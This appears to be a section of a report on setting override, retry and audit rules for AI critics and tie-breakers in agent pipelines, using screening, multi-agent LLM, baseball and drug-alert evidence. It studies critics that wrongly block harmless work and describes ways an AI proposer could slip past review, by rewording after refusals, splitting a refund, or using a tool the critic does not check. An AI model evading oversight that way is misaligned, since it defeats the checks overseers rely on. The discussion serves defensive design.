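| Woman's outcome | AI recalls | Overruled at arbitration | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

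Arbitration overturned 93 of about 437 correct AI recalls, roughly one in five. It kept nearly all the recalls for cancers found at that screening, but for cancers found later, it overruled the AI about as often as it did for healthy women. The arbiters could therefore hardly tell a correct recall from a false one when the cancer was found later. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, because a cancer counts as found at that screening only if the original human readers caught it.

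In some of the 93 recalls, the AI was right that the woman had cancer but wrong about where it was. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked only other places. An arbiter who checked only the places the AI marked would have found no cancer there. A critic can also block a harmful proposal while misidentifying the danger, so a tie-breaker should examine the whole proposal as well as the critic's stated reason.

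For about three quarters of the 93 women, the arbiters also had mammograms from an earlier screening, which the AI did not analyse. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbiters may have overruled some recalls because they saw no change between the two sets of images. This comparison may have made some early cancers look harmless, although more information usually helps a tie-breaker.

Arbitration overturned about 25 false recalls for every correct one. It therefore did more good than accepting every AI recall if missing a chance to find a cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. At the running example's ratio of 20, arbitration would be only slightly worthwhile.

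After arbitration, the human–AI pair was no worse than two human readers. It found 49.2% of all cancers, including those that surfaced later, compared with 48.0% for two humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the human–AI pair had flagged 34.0% of the cancers found at the next screening, compared with 12.8% for two humans. Afterward, the figures were 8.1% and 5.5%.

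In a companion study of five screening services, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated the same replacement but counted cancers before arbitration. Simulated cancer detection rose by at least 17.7%. A designer who tests a new critic without the tie-breaker can therefore overestimate how much harm the whole pipeline will prevent.

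With the AI, arbitrations also rose from 3,449 to 5,283 in Warren and colleagues' study, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Because the AI replaced half of the first-stage readings, total reading time still fell by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

Arbiters can also use AI to catch cases that the human readers passed. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional review by senior readers. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed most of the flags quickly, often after looking at earlier images. Learning how many of the 1,290 dismissed cases were early cancers like those in Warren and colleagues' study would take years of follow-up.

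### A model as judge

When models discuss a question, a designer can appoint another model as judge instead of asking for a vote or a consensus. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis posted online in 2026, compares all three methods. Under the judge protocol, three agents discuss a question for three rounds, and each then writes a final answer. A new agent with no assigned persona reads these answers and their reasoning, and writes the group's answer. Every discussion ended on schedule because a single judge cannot tie.

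The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3 70B, the larger of two models, except for SQuAD 2.0, where it gives an F1 score. The voting average excludes approval voting. The last task consists of difficult mathematics problems.

| Task | One model, reasoning step by step | Judge | Voting average | Consensus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.5 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.8 | 58.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
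| GPQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 78.2 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 66.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 26.7 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

The judge beat the voting average on four of the seven tasks and the consensus average on four. But a single model beat the judge on every task except StrategyQA. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, the judge beat a single model on five tasks, mostly by small margins. Discussions that ended with a judge or a vote took roughly 15 times as much computing time as a single model reasoning step by step, and consensus took about five times as much.

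Like the earlier debate experiments, these are limited because they used older models and treated all wrong answers as equally bad. The judge was also the same model as the agents it judged, so it probably shared many of their errors.

Kaesberg's judge could write an answer that none of the agents had proposed. In a pipeline, a tie-breaker with that freedom could introduce an action the critic never reviewed, so any new idea should go back through normal review.

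### Should the tie-breaker see the earlier opinions?

If the tie-breaker sees the reviewer's opinion before forming their own, they may adopt it, and the third vote is then no longer independent. But withholding the opinion entirely may cause the tie-breaker to miss a fact that only the reviewer found.

Screening services differ in whether and when readers see earlier opinions on a case. At four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's result during their first reading but could see it in the meeting that settled disputed cases. Warren and colleagues' arbiters had to look at the current and earlier images before they saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks. The researchers did not test whether hiding those opinions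 entirely would have improved decisions.

Kaesberg found that giving voters and judges the full discussion before the final decision made no measurable difference to accuracy. In a separate test, agents could challenge the group's answer. On most tasks, they challenged about 20% of answers when they saw only the answer, and about 10% when they also saw the discussion. On StrategyQA, the rate fell from about 70% to about 10%. Reading the arguments made the agents more likely to agree, but Kaesberg did not show them arguments for deliberately wrong answers, so the test did not measure how easily a bad argument would persuade them.

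A pipeline can record the tie-breaker's own verdict before showing it the critic's reasons and asking for a final verdict, as Warren and colleagues did. If the verdict changes, the tie-breaker should name the fact that changed it, such as a payment record it had overlooked. If no new fact explains the change, the critic's wording alone may have persuaded the tie-breaker, and the controller can send the case to a person or let the veto stand.

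## Limit repeated attempts and check whether the rule works

An override threshold offers little protection if the proposer can keep asking until somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the critic misses 10% of harmful proposals and judges every submission independently. The chance that a harmful proposal passes at least once in five tries is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The table shows what happens in the running example if the proposer resubmits each vetoed proposal unchanged until it passes or no attempts remain.

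| Tries allowed | Harmful proposals that pass (of 50) | Harmless proposals still blocked (of 950) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 195 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 200 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 272 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 410 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 0.0 | 651 |

The second try roughly breaks even, because it frees 85.5 harmless proposals but lets 4.5 harmful ones through. After that, few harmless proposals are left to free, and the loss grows quickly.

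Repeated appeals make an override panel less effective in the same way. The 3-of-4 rule reduced the loss on the 140 vetoed proposals from 95 to 41.7. If the proposer can take each refusal to a fresh panel, the loss rises to 51 with two hearings, 72 with three, 94 with four and 116 with five. The loss with five hearings is higher than the 95 that results from never overriding.

Real critics don't judge each submission independently. Li and Hai found that a model nearly always repeats its answer when asked the same question again, so resubmitting identical text may achieve little. But a proposer that rewords its proposal after each refusal could do better than chance by using the critic's reasons to remove whatever prompted the objection.

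### Decide what counts as a new attempt

A retry budget works only if rewording a proposal doesn't reset the count. The controller can tie the count to an action's effect instead of its description. For refunds, it might keep one count per customer and order. A $900 refund and three $300 refunds on the same order should then share a count, or the proposer can get around the limit by splitting the payment.

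The rule can also require a material change before the critic reviews a proposal again. If the critic refused a refund because it exceeded a spending limit, a lower amount is a material change, but a longer justification is not. New evidence, such as a payment record the critic had not seen, can also qualify. A program can check much of this by comparing the old and new actions and ignoring the text that argues for them.

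A revised proposal may still be wrong. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revise an answer once if a reviewing model rejected it. With the most helpful reviewer, the solver changed 24 wrong answers, replacing 12 with correct answers and 12 with different wrong ones. A revised proposal therefore needs a full review, not only a check that it answers the objection.

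If nothing material has changed, the earlier refusal should count as evidence. In the running example, a refusal by the critic multiplies the odds of harm by 9, and an approval divides them by 9. One refusal followed by one approval leaves the chance of harm at its original 1 in 20, just above 1 in 21, the chance below which releasing the proposal makes sense. After two refusals and an approval, the chance is 32%. An unchanged proposal should therefore need at least one more approval than refusals. The approvals should come from different reviewers or rest on different evidence.

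After a material change, the old refusals no longer count as votes, because they concern a different proposal. They should stay on the record so that the next reviewer can check whether the change dealt with the problem.

The rule also has to specify who can reopen a refused action. Claude Code lists recent denials, and the user can mark one for retry. Claude Code then notifies the model that it may retry the action, according to Anthropic.

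### Charge for failed challenges

A fixed limit applies equally to strong and weak cases. An alternative is to count only failed challenges toward the limit, as Major League Baseball began doing in 2026 for disputes over pitches. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone. Players can now challenge that call, and a camera system settles the dispute.

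Under the rules MLB (2025) announced, each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. The pitcher, catcher or batter must make the challenge immediately and without help from anyone else. The check takes about 15 seconds.

In the 2026 regular season, players challenged 10,557 calls, or 4.35 per game, and the cameras overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

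A simple formula describes the incentive. Let p be the chance that the challenge succeeds, B the benefit of correcting the call, and V the value of keeping the challenge for later. A challenge is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × V

If B and V are equal, the player should be more than 50% sure before challenging. Near the end of the game V approaches zero, so even a challenge that will probably fail is worth making. The season's figures fit this pattern. Over the season, players made an average of 1,005 challenges per inning in innings one to three, and 61% succeeded. In the ninth inning they made 1,366, and 40% succeeded.

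The penalty may not explain the whole difference. In MLB's 2025 spring training trial, the success rate of challenges fell from 60% in the first three innings to 46% in the ninth, although players challenged a slightly smaller share of pitches late in the game. MLB noted that veteran players appeared mostly in the early innings, so less experienced players may have made more of the late challenges.

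Limiting failed challenges also leaves some mistakes uncorrected. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) describes a June game in which Freddie Freeman of the Dodgers wanted to dispute a third strike but couldn't, because his teammate Andy Pages had just lost the team's last challenge by disputing a clear strike. Freeman had the best success rate among the team's regular players, at 71%, but made only seven challenges all season. In October, the manager barred Pages from challenging.

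If several AI proposers share one allowance, a careless one can use it up before another has a good case. Separate allowances prevent this. A periodic refill also helps. In baseball, a team with no challenges left receives one at the start of each extra inning.

A low success rate is a poor reason to take away someone's challenges. According to Baseball Savant's *What's New*, Bryce Harper had at one point in the season overturned 66% of the calls he could have, the highest share of any hitter. He finished with 26 failed challenges, more than any other player, and a success rate of 45%. He failed so often partly because he made many challenges, which also let him correct more of the umpires' mistakes.

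A pipeline differs from baseball in two important ways. Players have a reason to save challenges for later, but a model has none unless its designers supply one. The cameras also judge pitches very accurately, so a careless challenge rarely produces a wrong call. An override panel makes more mistakes, and each careless appeal gives it another chance to release something harmful. Penalizing failed appeals can reduce their number, but the panel still needs its threshold.

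### When overriding costs almost nothing

Drug-safety alerts show what happens when an override takes little more than a click. Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians when they order a drug that may be dangerous for the patient, for instance because of an allergy or another medicine. The clinician can usually dismiss the warning, sometimes after giving a reason, so the person proposing the order also decides whether to override the warning.

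*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Researchers checked samples of these overrides against patients' records and clinical guidelines, and judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. For drug allergy alerts, 63.4% to 100% of overrides were appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

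Asking for a reason seems to add only a small burden. The most common reasons in these studies were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of alerts, and in 37.7% of cases the records contained no reason.

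A written reason is more useful when it includes something that another person or a program can verify. If a clinician promises to monitor a patient, the override rule could require them to order the blood test before the prescription goes through. If a proposer wants to delete a database because a backup exists, the rule could require it to identify the backup so that the controller can confirm it is complete.

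### An alert that was nearly impossible to override

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger alert in a randomised trial published in 2010. It appeared at two Philadelphia medical centres when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together, the drugs can cause serious bleeding. Researchers call this kind of alert a "hard stop" because a clinician can't dismiss it and typically has to call the pharmacy to proceed.

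The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new hard-stop alert or to the existing procedure, which relied on pharmacists to intervene. Their orders generated 342 alerts. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had received treatment late.

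An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed both drugs and had to go without one. The measure shows that the alert changed what clinicians prescribed, but not whether each block was correct.

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, report that the alert delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it or led clinicians to stop warfarin by accident. They classify these consequences as not having worsened outcomes. The prescribing figures also don't count the bleeding that the alert prevented, so we can't tell from them whether it did more good than harm.

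Strom told HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* that hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", where stopping is the clinician's only acceptable option. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The combination in the trial was different, because some patients needed both drugs. Pipeline designers should likewise look for legitimate exceptions before they add a hard deny that no one can override.

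Later research is favourable to alerts in general, but much of it is weak. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. The randomised trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56), most of which did not allow for seasonal changes in prescribing. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of these found an improvement.

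Hard stops did better than dismissible alerts in three of four studies that compared them. Other studies reported delays in care and clinicians who avoided the blocked ordering route. An AI proposer might similarly avoid review by using a tool that the critic doesn't check. The log would then show fewer disputed actions even though the risk had not fallen.

### Why the override rate is not enough

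A high override rate does not by itself show that the critic is too weak or the overrider too lenient. In the running example, a perfect overrider would reverse 95 of the 140 vetoes, or 68%. An overrider who reversed 95 vetoes at random would have the same rate but would release about 31 harmful proposals and leave about 31 harmless ones blocked. These errors would cause a loss of about 641 units, while the perfect overrider would cause no loss on the vetoed proposals.

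Three studies of drug alerts show the same problem in real decisions. One, included in Poly and colleagues' review, examined dose alerts in intensive care. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts about drug interactions in primary care. The last column assumes that the sampled overrides were typical.

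| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |
| Kidney, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |
| Interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% | 19 |

Clinicians overrode the dose alerts most often, but those alerts had the fewest inappropriate overrides. The assumption that the samples were typical is questionable. The interactions study, for example, took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and other clinicians may have been more careful.

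A low override rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the critic is accurate, that the overrider defers too much, or that the proposer has stopped suggesting anything the critic might refuse.

### How to audit the rule

Someone has to audit individual decisions to find out which explanation is right. The audit should sample overridden vetoes, upheld vetoes and proposals that the critic never vetoed. The table shows what a complete audit would find in the running example if a panel used the 3-of-4 rule.

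| Group | Proposals | Harmful | Harmless | Loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden vetoes | 79.0 | 1.2 | 77.8 | 24.5 |
| Upheld vetoes | 61.0 | 43.8 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Never vetoed | 860.0 | 5.0 | 855.0 | 100.0 |

These counts give the error rates of the critic and the panel. If the auditors check only part of a group, they scale up the results. For example, each mistake in a one-in-ten sample counts as about ten in the whole group.

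Most of the loss comes from the five harmful proposals that the critic missed. No override rule can stop them, and an audit of vetoes alone would not include them.

These misses are also the hardest to find. If auditors check 100 of the 860 unvetoed proposals at random, they have a 54% chance of finding none of the five. Even if they find no harmful proposals in the sample, the true share could still be about 3%, which would mean 26 harmful proposals and more than 500 units of harm. Auditors can sample more heavily from actions that would do more harm if they went wrong, if they correct for this when they scale up the results. They can also insert harmful test proposals, with execution switched off, to see how many the critic catches, but these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

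Upheld vetoes need checking because any wrongful blocks still in force are among them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* sampled 200 drug alerts that physicians had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so physicians had accepted at least 154 irrelevant alerts. An audit of overrides alone would have missed these. The sample covered 20 medications chosen because their alerts were frequently overridden, so the figures don't represent all the system's alerts.

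The closest decisions are the best test of the threshold. If the panel works as assumed, about 1 in 35 proposals released by a 3–1 vote is harmful, compared with about 1 in 3 blocked by a 2–2 vote. The break-even point is 1 in 21. The threshold is too loose if the audit finds that more than 1 in 21 of the 3–1 releases are harmful, and too strict if it finds that fewer than 1 in 21 of the 2–2 blocks are.

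The log should distinguish vetoes that the overrider found correct from those that stood only for lack of evidence against them. Baseball makes this distinction in its older video review system, which covers calls such as whether a runner was safe. KSL reported that teams challenged 1,294 calls under this system in 2026. Officials overturned 52.9% of them, confirmed 18.8%, and let the other 28.4% stand because there was no clear and convincing evidence against them. If many vetoes in a pipeline stand only for lack of evidence, better evidence may help more than a different threshold.

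Auditors also need a reliable way to decide which proposals were harmful. A blocked action never ran, so they may have to try it on a copy of the system or ask an expert who can see facts that emerged later. They should judge each proposal before they see what the critic and the overrider decided. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, people who judged the same overrides usually agreed, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But raters who apply the same written criteria can agree and still be wrong.

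### Which proposals the critic rejects

Tanveer's experiment shows why the number of rejections is a poor measure of a critic's value. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 52 of the 100 problems correctly on its own. The solver itself, gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B each reviewed the same answers without seeing the correct ones. After a rejection, the solver revised its answer once and that revision became final without another review, so a reviewer could demand a second attempt but could not block the result.

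| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | 52% |
| The solver itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The solver rejected more than twice as many answers as gpt-oss-20b did, but its reviews led to fewer repairs. It caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected about a third of the correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B rejected only two answers even though nearly half of the solver's answers were wrong, so a log of its rejections could wrongly suggest that the solver was doing well. Llama-3.1-8B's reviews doubled the amount of computation and did not change any final answers.

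The final scores also don't show all the damage that self-review could have done. The solver wrongly rejected 18 of its own correct answers, but in 15 cases it then gave the same answer again. It changed the other three to wrong answers. If the rejections had been binding vetoes, all 18 correct answers would have been blocked. A designer who gives an advisory critic a veto should therefore measure how often the critic objects to good proposals, even if its objections have done little harm so far.

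The experiment is a small pilot with one solver. The gain from gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but its difference from self-review in final accuracy could be (p = 0.238). The software also couldn't read 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and counted them as acceptances, so that model may catch errors better than the table suggests.

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision, or how often its rejections are right, should matter more than how many errors it detects. That advice depends on the costs and on what happens after a rejection. If the two reviewers kept their error rates in the running example and their vetoes were final, the expected loss would be about 475 with self-review and 456 with gpt-oss-20b. Self-review would do better if a wrongful pass were more than about 21 times as bad as a wrongful block.

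An override panel would make self-review's advantage much larger. With the panel of four and the best threshold for each reviewer, the loss would fall to about 229 with self-review but only to about 449 with gpt-oss-20b. This is because the panel can correct many of self-review's wrongful blocks but none of gpt-oss-20b's wrongful passes. However, the panel would have to consider about 372 vetoes instead of 46. The extra reviews would be worthwhile if each cost less than about 0.17 units.

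### Change the critic or the threshold

Replacing the critic also changes how much evidence an override needs. In this example, the required likelihood ratio would be about 2.6 with self-review, because most of its vetoes would be mistaken, and about 31 with gpt-oss-20b. A threshold that suits one critic could therefore be far too strict or too loose for the other.

If the audit shows that the panel makes mistakes on close votes, the natural fix is to change the threshold. If the same kind of harmless proposal keeps reaching the panel, it makes more sense to correct the critic. Anthropic's advice for Claude Code follows this approach. Repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, so the user should add the destination to the trusted list. For a single unusual action, the user can state the intention and let the agent retry. A command that should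 always run without review can have an "allow" rule.

A permanent exception needs more care than a single override because it also applies to cases that nobody has examined. Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule for shell commands can let a destructive option through without being checked by the classifier. Claude Code has a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier despite such rules, which adds some delay. Claude Code also ignores auto-mode rules stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise contain its own exceptions.

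After any of these changes, the designer should repeat the audit on new cases, because a threshold chosen to fit one set of decisions tends to look better on that set than it is.
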